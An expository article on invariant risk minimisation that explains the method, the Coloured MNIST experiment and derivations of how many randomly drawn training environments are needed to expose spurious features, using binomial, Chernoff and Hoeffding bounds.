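# How many training environments invariant risk minimisation needs to separate stable from spurious features

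## What does invariant risk minimisation try to learn, and what is an environment?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictive model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method to address a common failure in machine learning, where a model does well on data that resemble its training set but badly once the setting changes. IRM compares sources, so it needs at least two. How many more it needs depends on how the sources differ.

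### Why pooled data favour the wrong feature

The usual illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a neural network can classify most of its training set correctly by the colour of the ground. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

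Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with wildlife cameras, which stay in one spot and photograph the same background every time. They trained a classifier on images from ten cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of other images from those cameras and 41% of images from nine cameras not used in training, although the region and species were the same.

Standard training does little to prevent this, because it lowers the average error over all the training examples pooled together, and using the colour of the ground lowers that average quickly. Lopez-Paz (2026) suggests in *Against All Likelihood* that the model then settles on the simple rule that fits the majority and memorises the exceptions one by one. Training error reaches zero, but memorising the beach cows doesn't help the model recognise a new one.

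In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) points out a catch in the cow example. The shape of a cow goes with the label "cow" every time, while grass goes with it perhaps 90% of the time, so ordinary training would come to rely on shape if given unlimited photographs. More data of the same kind will not help in the harder cases, where the misleading feature is the better predictor in the training data.

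### Environments and the worst case

An environment, or domain, is a probability distribution over inputs and labels. One hospital's patients and their diagnoses form an environment, as do the animals that pass one camera. Write $e$ for an environment and $(X^e, Y^e)$ for an input and its label there. A feature is stable, or invariant, if its relation to the label is the same in every environment of interest. It is spurious if it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% do in another's, grass is spurious by this definition. The word is used more narrowly elsewhere. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead call such features "environmental", because a feature can be a genuine effect of the label and still shift between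 environments.

A loss function $\ell$ scores how far a prediction is from the true label. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ of equal size, it looks for the predictor with the smallest total risk,

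$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f),$$

and in practice estimates each risk by the average loss on the training examples.

Out-of-distribution generalisation means good performance on distributions other than the ones that supplied the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues measure it by the worst-case risk over a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, which contains the training environments and all the others in which the model might have to work:

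$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

A small regression problem from Arjovsky's thesis shows how much the two goals can differ. Let $X_1$ be a standard normal variable, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus standard normal noise, and let $X_2$ be $\beta Y$ plus standard normal noise, where the number $\beta$ depends on the environment. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables puts weight $1/(\beta^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\beta/(\beta^2+1)$ on $X_2$. With $\beta = 10$ these weights are about 0.01 and 0.10, so nearly all of the prediction comes from $X_2$. In an environment where $\beta = -200$, this same predictor returns roughly minus twenty times the true value. A regression on $X_1$ alone has weight 1 in every environment. It is less accurate in training, but it is the only linear rule whose worst-case risk is finite when $\beta$ can take any value.

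The worst case may not be the right target. One could instead average the risk over a meta-distribution, a probability distribution from which the environments are drawn. Arjovsky concedes that ERM is essentially the best available method if training and test environments are independent draws from one meta-distribution, only the average matters, and nothing else is known about the problem. The argument for IRM depends on wanting protection against unusual environments, or on knowing that some relation stays fixed while others change.

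### The objective

The idea of searching for what stays fixed comes from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding causes that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The distribution of a quantity given all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, so the method tests which sets of variables have this property across environments. When the variables are pixels, no fixed set of them means "cow" in every photograph, so Arjovsky and colleagues searched over learned features instead.

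Their objective splits the predictor in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction; $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

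The sum on the left is the ERM objective, to which IRM adds the constraint. For a given environment, $\arg\min$ is the set of classifiers $\bar w$ with the lowest possible risk on the features $\Phi$ supplies, and the constraint requires the same $w$ to belong to this set in every training environment. The problem therefore has two levels, because checking a candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate minimisation for each environment.

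"Lowest risk" here means lowest squared error or cross-entropy, the two standard losses, which score the predicted probability or value, not only the final yes or no. Under either loss, the best classifier outputs the average label among inputs with the given features. The constraint therefore holds exactly when, for each feature value, this average is the same in every training environment where the value occurs. A representation that discards all information about the input can also satisfy the constraint if label frequencies are the same in every environment. Minimising the sum of risks is meant to rule out such useless solutions.

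The constraint covers only the training environments, so a relation that is constant across $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ may not be constant across $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ if those environments are numerous and varied enough.

Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so they proposed a version called IRMv1:

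$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is now a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies this output. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the rate at which the risk changes as $w$ moves away from 1.0. If scaling all the predictions up or down a little would reduce the risk in some environment, the rate there is not zero, and its square adds a penalty. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ weights the penalty, and at $\lambda = 0$ IRMv1 is ERM. The penalty detects only improvements that come from rescaling, so it is weaker than the full constraint, and this difference matters in some of the cases where IRM fails.

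### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on a problem in which they controlled the spurious feature. They took images from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and gave each a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but sometimes used the opposite colour. The probability of using the opposite colour was 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

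A rule based on the digit's shape is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. Unlike in the cow example, the label noise keeps colour the better predictor in training even with unlimited images.

A classifier that sees only colour cannot satisfy the IRM constraint, because the probability that a red image has label 1 is 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.9 in the second. The classifier has to output one number for red, and no number is the best one in both environments. For digit shape, the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both. Counting mistakes would not reveal the problem with colour, since "red means 1" is the most accurate colour rule in both environments.

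In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem to two inputs, shape and colour, each $+1$ or $-1$ like the label, so the IRMv1 penalty can be computed by hand. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the prediction is $c$ times the colour. The average of colour times label is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so the rates of change used in the penalty are $c^2 - 0.6c$ and $c^2 - 0.8c$. Apart from $c = 0$, the first is zero only at $c = 0.6$ and the second only at $c = 0.8$. If the prediction is instead $c$ times the shape, both rates are $c^2 - 0.5c$, and $c = 0.5$ makes both zero.

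The same arithmetic shows why $\lambda$ has to be large. The compromise $c = 0.7$ on colour has a total risk of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule, and its squared rates add up to only 0.0098. The shape rule therefore has the lower penalised risk only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

In the two-input version, ERM uses both inputs, but the colour always determines the sign of its prediction. When the colour relation reverses, ERM is wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. The shape rule, which IRM selects, still has a loss of 0.375.

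The 2019 experiment, with real images and a small neural network, gave these accuracies, where the measured figures are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible stable rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

No rule can average more than 85% on fresh data from the two training environments, so the ERM network had presumably memorised some of its noisy examples as well as learning the colour. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test, where it was about six points below that of a network given no colour information.

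IRM still does better than ERM in tests of the same design. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three mechanisms to plant shortcuts in three text collections, again with two training environments and the shortcut reversed at test. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training set. They also note that IRM's practical value is still disputed, because large benchmarks with naturally occurring environments have shown no consistent advantage. In the designed tests, the experimenter makes sure the shortcut varies.

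### The number of environments and the number of samples

Coloured MNIST has 50,000 training images and two environments. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) describe the general construction, which splits the images at random into groups and gives each group its own colouring probability. The colouring creates the environments, because two random halves of one dataset otherwise follow the same distribution and count as one environment. Choe and colleagues observe that if the colouring probability is the same in both groups, no algorithm can distinguish the stable relation from the spurious one, however many images each group contains.

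More images do make the estimates for each environment more precise. With 25,000 images, an estimate of an 80% agreement rate has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, so it is easily distinguished from 90%. With 25 images, the standard error is eight points, nearly as large as the ten-point difference between the two rates.

Theorists often set this second problem aside by assuming unlimited samples in each environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues do so explicitly, to study the objective apart from the effects of finite data. Kamath and colleagues also work mostly with whole distributions, but they warn that IRM is very fragile to sampling. A predictor that is exactly invariant across the true distributions may not be invariant across finite samples from them, because chance alone makes the best classifier differ slightly between samples. A method's environment complexity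 is the number of environments it needs to succeed, usually assuming unlimited data in each. Limited data can increase this number but never reduce it.

Coloured MNIST needs two environments. Arjovsky proved this in his thesis for a family of problems that includes Coloured MNIST. He showed that, for all but a negligible set of pairs of colouring probabilities, any representation that satisfies the full constraint in two environments has discarded the colour. Problems in this family have a single two-valued spurious feature, and its relation to the label has to differ between the two environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep-learning theory, includes the warning that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colouring probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone who collects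 data from whichever hospitals agree to take part has no such control, and a given spurious feature may not behave differently from one hospital to another.

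## How many random environments are needed before enough of them expose a spurious feature?

Suppose a team trains a model to read X-rays from $n$ hospitals picked at random from a large population. Some marking on the images agrees with the diagnosis at about the same rate in most hospitals but at a clearly different rate in a few. If the sample includes none of those few, the marking looks as stable as a real sign of disease, and nothing in the data leads IRM to discard it. The number of hospitals the team needs therefore depends on how common the unusual ones are.

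The binomial distribution and two standard inequalities turn this into a formula. What follows is an elementary derivation, not a theorem about IRM.

### The binomial model

An environment is revealing for a given spurious feature if the feature's relation to the label there visibly differs from the usual one. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly drawn environment is revealing. If the $n$ environments are independent draws from one meta-distribution, the number $K$ of revealing ones among them has a binomial distribution,

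$$\Pr[K = r] = \binom{n}{r} p^r (1-p)^{n-r},$$

with mean $np$. Suppose a method needs at least $k$ revealing environments. The sample fails if $K \le k-1$, and the task is to find the smallest $n$ for which this happens with probability at most $\delta$, the accepted failure probability.

The proved results for IRM have no counterpart to $p$. In effect, they count every new environment, as if $p$ were 1. In his thesis, Arjovsky gives fixed numbers of environments, provided that they lie in "general position", meaning roughly that none repeats information the others supply. He shows that the exceptions have measure zero for linear models, and he believed that something similar holds for nonlinear models but could not find how to state it.

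$p$ may be smaller for two reasons. Hospitals share equipment and routines, so many of them may be nearly identical as environments. A difference also has to be large enough to notice. Suppose the rate at which a colour agrees with the label varies uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9 across environments. No two environments then have exactly the same rate, but $p$ depends on how large a difference counts as visible. If the rate has to differ from the middle value of 0.8 by at least 0.05, $p$ is 0.5. If it has to differ by at least 0.09, $p$ is 0.1.

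The definition also refers to a "usual" relation, which the learner isn't given. It can only compare environments. If all revealing environments share one alternative relation, a sample made up entirely of them is as uninformative as a sample with none, and for $k=1$ the chance of failure is $(1-p)^n + p^n$. The second term matters only when $p$ is large. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it raises the required number of environments from seven to eight, while with $p = 0.1$ and 44 environments it equals $10^{-44}$. The calculations below leave it out.

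They also assume that revealing environments can be distinguished from the others, which can be difficult with limited data. For IRM the result is a minimum, because changes in several spurious features can cancel out. This is why Rosenfeld and colleagues find that linear IRM needs environments in proportion to the number of spurious features.

### When one revealing environment is enough

With $k = 1$ the sample fails only if every environment in it is unrevealing. Each one is unrevealing with probability $1-p$, and the draws are independent, so the chance of failure is exactly $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

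$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $4.605/0.1054 = 43.7$, so the team needs 44 hospitals. One hospital in ten would expose the feature, so on average the first such hospital turns up at the tenth draw. The team needs many more than ten because there is a 35% chance that the first ten hospitals include none that expose it.

Since $-\ln(1-p)$ is at least $p$, the simpler expression $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ is always sufficient. It gives 47 in this example. It is also fairly close for rare events, because the exact requirement before rounding is at least 72% of it whenever $p$ is 0.5 or less.

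The required number of environments depends more strongly on how rare revealing environments are than on the allowed failure probability. Cutting the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the requirement, from 44 to 88, while making revealing environments ten times rarer multiplies it by about ten. If the chance of drawing a revealing environment is zero ($p = 0$), no number of environments is enough.

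In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of that last case, familiar from Coloured MNIST, for spurious features that equal a fixed multiple of the label plus noise. They conclude that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. They measure diversity by $\gamma$, the largest spread between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the stable ones. In tests on synthetic data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that their method correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

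Their $\gamma$ describes how far apart the environments in hand are, and a single extreme environment can make it large, whereas the revealing probability $p$ describes how often such an environment turns up. Under both, the practical advice is to choose environments for their differences instead of drawing them blindly. A team that can choose its hospitals this way may raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and would then need seven hospitals instead of 44.

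### When several are needed

A team may want more than one revealing environment. A single odd hospital could be the result of a coding error, and a team that sets some hospitals aside for validation may find that the revealing one is among them. For general $k$ the exact chance of failure is the sum

$$\Pr[K \le k-1] = \sum_{r=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{r} p^r (1-p)^{n-r}.$$

A computer can find the smallest suitable $n$ by trying values in turn. The equation has no simple solution for $n$, so a simple formula requires a bound.

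The standard tool is the Chernoff bound, which gives an exponentially small upper limit on the chance that the number of independent events that occur is far from its mean. In *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, Mulzer (2018) notes that almost every algorithms textbook contains the bound, and traces one common form to the textbook by Motwani and Raghavan. Only the lower tail matters here, because extra environments that expose the spurious feature do no harm.

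Write $a = k-1$ and take any number $t > 0$. The count $K$ is at most $a$ exactly when $e^{-tK}$ is at least $e^{-ta}$. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its mean divided by that level, so

$$\Pr[K \le a] \ \le\ e^{ta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-tK}\big].$$

The count is a sum of $n$ independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means. Hence

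$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-tK}\big] = \big(1 - p + p e^{-t}\big)^n.$$

This holds for every $t$, so one can pick the $t$ that makes the bound smallest. Let $q = a/n$ be the share of revealing environments at which the sample just fails, with $0 < q < p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{-t} = q(1-p)/\big(p(1-q)\big)$, and substituting this back gives

$$\Pr[K \le qn] \ \le\ e^{-n D(q\|p)}, \qquad D(q\|p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

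The relative entropy $D(q\|p)$ measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability $q$ is from one that lands heads with probability $p$. Another of Mulzer's proofs shows why it appears. The $q$-coin is at least $e^{nD(q\|p)}$ times as likely as the $p$-coin to produce any given sequence of $n$ tosses with at most $qn$ heads. All such sequences together have probability at most 1 under the $q$-coin, so they have probability at most $e^{-nD(q\|p)}$ under the $p$-coin.

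When $k = 1$, $q$ is zero and the relative entropy equals $-\ln(1-p)$. The bound is then $(1-p)^n$, the exact answer from before.

Relative entropy is awkward to solve for $n$, so the usual next step gives up some accuracy. Let $\mu = np$ be the expected number of revealing environments, and write $a = (1-\eta)\mu$, so that $\eta$ is the shortfall as a fraction of the expected number. Since $1 + x \le e^x$ for every $x$, the term $1 - p + pe^{-t}$ is at most $\exp\big(-p(1-e^{-t})\big)$. Choosing $e^{-t} = 1-\eta$ turns the bound into

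$$\Pr[K \le (1-\eta)\mu] \ \le\ \exp\big(-\mu\,[\eta + (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)]\big).$$

The power series of the logarithm shows that $(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$ is at least $-\eta + \eta^2/2$. The bracket is therefore at least $\eta^2/2$, and

$$\Pr[K \le (1-\eta)np] \ \le\ e^{-\eta^2 np/2}.$$

To get the number of environments, set $L = \ln(1/\delta)$ and require the exponent $\eta^2\mu/2$ to be at least $L$. Because $\eta = (\mu - a)/\mu$, this means $(\mu - a)^2 \ge 2L\mu$, or

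$$\mu^2 - 2(a + L)\mu + a^2 \ge 0.$$

The larger root of this quadratic is $a + L + \sqrt{L^2 + 2aL}$. Dividing by $p$ and restoring $a = k-1$ gives a sufficient number of environments:

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{(k-1) + L + \sqrt{L^2 + 2(k-1)L}}{p}.$$

When $k$ is much larger than $L$, the first term dominates and the required number of environments approaches $k/p$, the number at which the expected count equals $k$. With $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a method that needs 1,000 revealing environments requires 10,997 in total, about a tenth more than $k/p$. When $k$ is small, the required number is a multiple of $\ln(1/\delta)/p$, and most of the environments are needed to guard against an unlucky draw. At $k = 1$ the formula gives $2\ln(1/\delta)/p$, twice what is necessary, because replacing the bracket by $\eta^2/2$ halves it at $\eta = 1$, so the exact expression is the better choice there.

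Engineers who design controllers for uncertain systems have the same problem. They test a design under random conditions, and need to know how many tests make it unlikely that a design with a high failure rate will show only a few failures. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive sharper formulas for this binomial tail. One of them, in the present notation, is

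$$n \ \ge\ \frac{(k-1) + L + \sqrt{2(k-1)L}}{p},$$

which lacks the $L^2$ under the root and so does not double the answer at $k = 1$. Another is $1.59\,(L + k - 1)/p$. For $k = 5$, $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the various methods compare as follows:

| Method | Environments |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial sum | 113 |
| Chernoff bound with relative entropy | 130 |
| Alamo and colleagues, with the factor 1.59 | 137 |
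| Alamo and colleagues, with the square root | 147 |
| Simplified Chernoff bound | 163 |

The simplified bound overestimates the number of environments needed by 44%. That would matter to someone recruiting hospitals, who should compute the exact sum, but it doesn't change how the answer depends on $k$, $p$ and $\delta$. *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (Kuszmaul, 2025) gives a proof with lower bounds that match up to constant factors in the exponent, so a tighter inequality could improve the constants but not the general form.

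### Many spurious features

The calculation so far covers one spurious feature, but a set of images will contain many. Suppose there are $m$ spurious features, each revealed by a random environment with probability at least $p$, and the sample must contain $k$ revealing environments for each feature.

The union bound says that the chance of any of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. The chance that at least one feature lacks its $k$ revealing environments is therefore at most $m$ times the largest chance for a single feature. It is enough to hold each of these to $\delta/m$, which means using $L = \ln(m/\delta)$ in the formulas above. For $k = 1$,

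$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, $m$. With $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one feature requires 44 environments, 1,000 features require 110, and a million require 175.

The union bound holds however the features are related, because it adds their probabilities instead of multiplying them, but it can overestimate the number of hospitals needed. If all 1,000 features come from the same brand of scanner, any hospital that exposes one exposes them all, so 44 hospitals are enough, whereas the bound gives 110. If the features vary independently, the exact calculation also gives 110. Any other pattern of dependence gives a requirement from 44 to 110. The environments do need to be independent, because the factor $(1-p)^n$ comes from multiplying probabilities across them. If the hospitals are related,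 the calculated requirement can be far too low.

If the features have different revealing probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the condition for $k=1$ is that the sum of all the $(1-p_j)^n$ is at most $\delta$. The number of environments needed then depends almost entirely on the features least likely to be exposed. For example, if 999 features have probability 0.5 and one has probability 0.01, together they require 459 environments, the same number as the rare feature alone. If all 1,000 had probability 0.01, they would require 1,146.

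The next table gives the results for $\delta = 0.01$. Each column is exact for its setting except the second, which uses the union bound, and the last, which uses the simplified formula.

| Revealing probability $p$ | $k=1$, one feature | $k=1$, 1,000 features | $k=5$, one feature | $k=5$, one feature, simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 17 | 19 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 110 | 113 | 163 |
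| 0.01 | 459 | 1,146 | 1,157 | 1,623 |

Requiring five revealing environments instead of one raises the number of environments needed by about as much as covering 1,000 features instead of one. At $p = 0.1$, requiring five revealing environments for each of 1,000 features takes 198 environments by the exact sum with the union bound, and 306 by the simplified formula.

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) combine the same two inequalities in a proof about learning in general. They also draw domains independently from a meta-distribution, and they want to rule out prediction rules that look good in every sampled domain but fail in more than a share $\gamma$ of all domains (not the $\gamma$ of Zhou and colleagues). For a single bad rule, they count the domains in a fresh sample of $n$ where it fails. The Chernoff bound shows that this count exceeds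 $\gamma n/2$ with probability at least one half, once $n$ is larger than some constant divided by $\gamma$. They don't specify the constant, but putting $\eta = 1/2$ into the simplified bound above shows that 5.6 is enough. A separate result then reduces the possibly infinite set of rules to a finite one, and a union bound over rules completes the argument. The proof counts a domain against a rule when the rule's error there is too high, so it does not use invariance.

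A closer relative on the side of invariance is the work of Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*. Their method assigns a probability to every candidate set of stable features and updates it on the data. They prove that the probability left on wrong sets shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of

$$A\, e^{-\kappa s E \mu_{\min}},$$

where $E$ is the number of environments, $s$ the number of samples in each, $\kappa$ a constant between 0 and 1, and $\mu_{\min}$ the average discrepancy between environments under the wrong set that is hardest to detect. The factor $A$ grows with the number of candidate sets. This has the same structure as $m(1-p)^n$, a count of candidates multiplied by something that decays exponentially in the number of environments. Since $\mu_{\min}$ is an average over environments, a relation that seldom changes makes it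 small, as a small $p$ does here.

If the candidates are sets of features, $d$ features give $2^d$ candidates. The natural logarithm of $2^d$ is about $0.69d$, so a union bound over the sets makes the required number of environments grow in proportion to $d$ instead of $\log d$.

The numbers of samples and environments both appear in that exponent, but extra samples cannot replace a missing environment. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, several candidate sets remained with two environments, and only one remained with three.

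### If no violation has appeared

A team that has already collected $n$ environments can use the same equation in reverse and look for changes in each feature's relation to the label. Zhou and colleagues suggest computing the correlation between the feature and the label in each environment, then subtracting the smallest from the largest. In the two-input version of Coloured MNIST, this difference is 0.2 for colour and zero for shape.

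Suppose a feature shows no change in any of the $n$ environments. If its revealing probability were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that make this chance smaller than $\delta$ are hard to reconcile with the record. The others satisfy

$$p \ \le\ 1 - \delta^{1/n} \ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

and the right-hand side is an upper confidence limit at level $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, which gives the "rule of three" familiar from medicine: if something has not happened in $n$ cases, its rate may still be as high as $3/n$.

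In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact limit for small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain initial dose. A trial needs seven patients, none of whom loses hearing, to conclude with 90% confidence that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%. Their formula for the number of patients is the $k=1$ formula above, with patients in place of hospitals.

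For environments, the limits at 95% confidence are these:

| Environments without a violation | Largest $p$ still compatible | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | no useful limit |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Five hospitals that agree are thus compatible with a feature whose relation to the diagnosis changes in nearly half of all hospitals. With 60 that agree, the relation could still change in one hospital in twenty. IRM aims at the worst case over all environments, so it requires $p = 0$, which is stronger than a small upper limit on $p$. No finite number of environments that agree can establish that $p = 0$.

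The limit is not an estimate of $p$, which may well be zero, as it is for a feature that really is stable. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, describes a similar problem in which the rule of three can overstate the frequency of side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale.

A model usually keeps many features, and a team that searches 1,000 candidates for those with a clean record will pick some that have one by chance. The union bound corrects for this by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/m$, where $m$ is the number of candidates. With 60 environments and 1,000 candidates, the limit that holds for all the clean features at once is 15%, three times the limit for a single feature chosen in advance.

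### Why the revealing probability is seldom known

Everything above treats $p$ as given, which it can be in a simulation. Wu and colleagues generate data with three features and, in each environment after the first, change how one, two or all three of them, chosen at random, are generated. If they alter one feature per environment, any particular feature changes with probability one third. They used at most five environments, four of them altered, so a given feature has a 20% chance of never changing. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 12 altered environments. As the model predicts, their method converged on the right features faster when they altered more features at a time.

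Outside simulations, the first difficulty is that $p$ assumes environments are drawn at random from a population. Wu and colleagues say that in practice the study design fixes the environments, as distinct sites, periods or experimental conditions, and they use random draws only to let the number of environments grow in their proofs. If hospitals with unusual equipment are less likely to join a study, the revealing probability is lower in the sample than in the population where the model will be used, and the study's data will not show the difference.

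The analyst also partly decides what counts as one environment. Wu and colleagues recommend merging similar conditions when each has too few samples. They do this in a gene expression study with 6,169 features, where they pool all the samples with altered genes into a single environment. Merging reduces $n$ and also changes $p$. A larger environment is more likely to contain unusual cases, but the usual cases dilute the difference they make.

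Estimating $p$ from data doesn't help much, because a precise estimate takes more environments than finding a revealing one. Suppose the true value is 0.1 and a team has 44 environments, enough for a 99% chance of at least one revealing environment. The expected number of revealing environments is 4.4, with a standard deviation of 2, so the team's estimate of $p$ could easily be 0.05 or 0.15. Estimating $p$ to within a tenth of its value would take about 900 environments, far more than the 44 the team already has.

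The estimate would also require knowing which feature to watch. Someone who suspects a shortcut, such as the background of an animal photograph, can check camera by camera how often the relation changes, but this is impossible for a shortcut nobody has thought of. Images also have no definite list of features to count for $m$, although an error in $m$ matters far less than one in $p$ because $m$ enters only through its logarithm.

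A team with a fixed number of environments can use the formula without knowing $p$, by solving for the smallest $p$ at which the sample would expose a spurious feature with probability $1-\delta$. With five hospitals and $\delta = 0.01$, a spurious feature has a 99% chance of being exposed only if at least 60% of hospitals would expose it. With 50 hospitals, the figure is 9%. Someone who knows how hospitals differ would have to judge whether the spurious features in a particular dataset are that easy to expose.

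## What if each environment gives only noisy evidence?

The count of 44 hospitals depends on a team being able to tell a revealing hospital from an ordinary one. With 25 X-rays from each, it often can't, because an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of eight points. A team that discards every feature whose agreement rate appears to change at one hospital will therefore discard stable features too.

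The exact IRM constraint is just as strict, as Kamath and colleagues show in the two-input version of Coloured MNIST. They take three environments in which the shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the colour disagrees 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. With these exact rates, IRM finds an invariant predictor. They then shift each rate by at most half a percentage point, about the sampling error expected from 7,500 images per environment. Now only the predictor that always outputs zero makes the IRMv1 penalty exactly zero. With a moderate weight $\lambda$ on the penalty, IRMv1 can tolerate these small shifts, and Kamath and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ only as the sample size grows.

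### Counting flags

A more forgiving rule counts how often a feature looks unstable. Suppose that in each environment a test flags the feature if its relation to the label looks different from the usual one. Let $q$ be the chance that the test flags a given stable feature in one environment, and $p$ the chance that it flags a given spurious one. This $p$ is still the revealing probability, but a change now counts as visible only if the test detects it in the available data. The team rejects a feature if the test flags it in more than a fraction $t$ of the $n$ environments, where $t$ is between $q$ and $p$.

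The rule can go wrong by keeping a spurious feature that drew too few flags or by rejecting a stable one that drew too many. If the flags in different environments are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits both errors. It says that the average of $n$ independent quantities between 0 and 1 lies above its mean by $c$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nc^2}$, and the same holds below the mean. Hence

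$$\Pr[\text{keep a spurious feature}] \le e^{-2n(p-t)^2}, \qquad \Pr[\text{reject a stable feature}] \le e^{-2n(t-q)^2}.$$

Raising $t$ protects the stable features at the cost of keeping more spurious ones. At the midpoint, $t = (p+q)/2$, both bounds equal $e^{-n(p-q)^2/2}$. Each of $m$ candidate features is either stable or spurious, so it can go wrong in only one of the two ways, and the union bound puts the chance of any mistake at no more than $m\,e^{-n(p-q)^2/2}$. This is at most $\delta$ if

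$$n \ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(m/\delta)}{(p-q)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.05$, 100 features and $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm is 9.21 and the squared gap is 0.0625, so 295 environments are enough.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it allows for flags as unpredictable as a fair coin, and a flag that comes up 5% of the time varies much less. The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound takes this into account. It limits the two errors to $e^{-nD(t\|p)}$ and $e^{-nD(t\|q)}$, and the best threshold is the one that makes them equal:

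$$t = \frac{\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}{\ln\frac{p}{q} + \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}.$$

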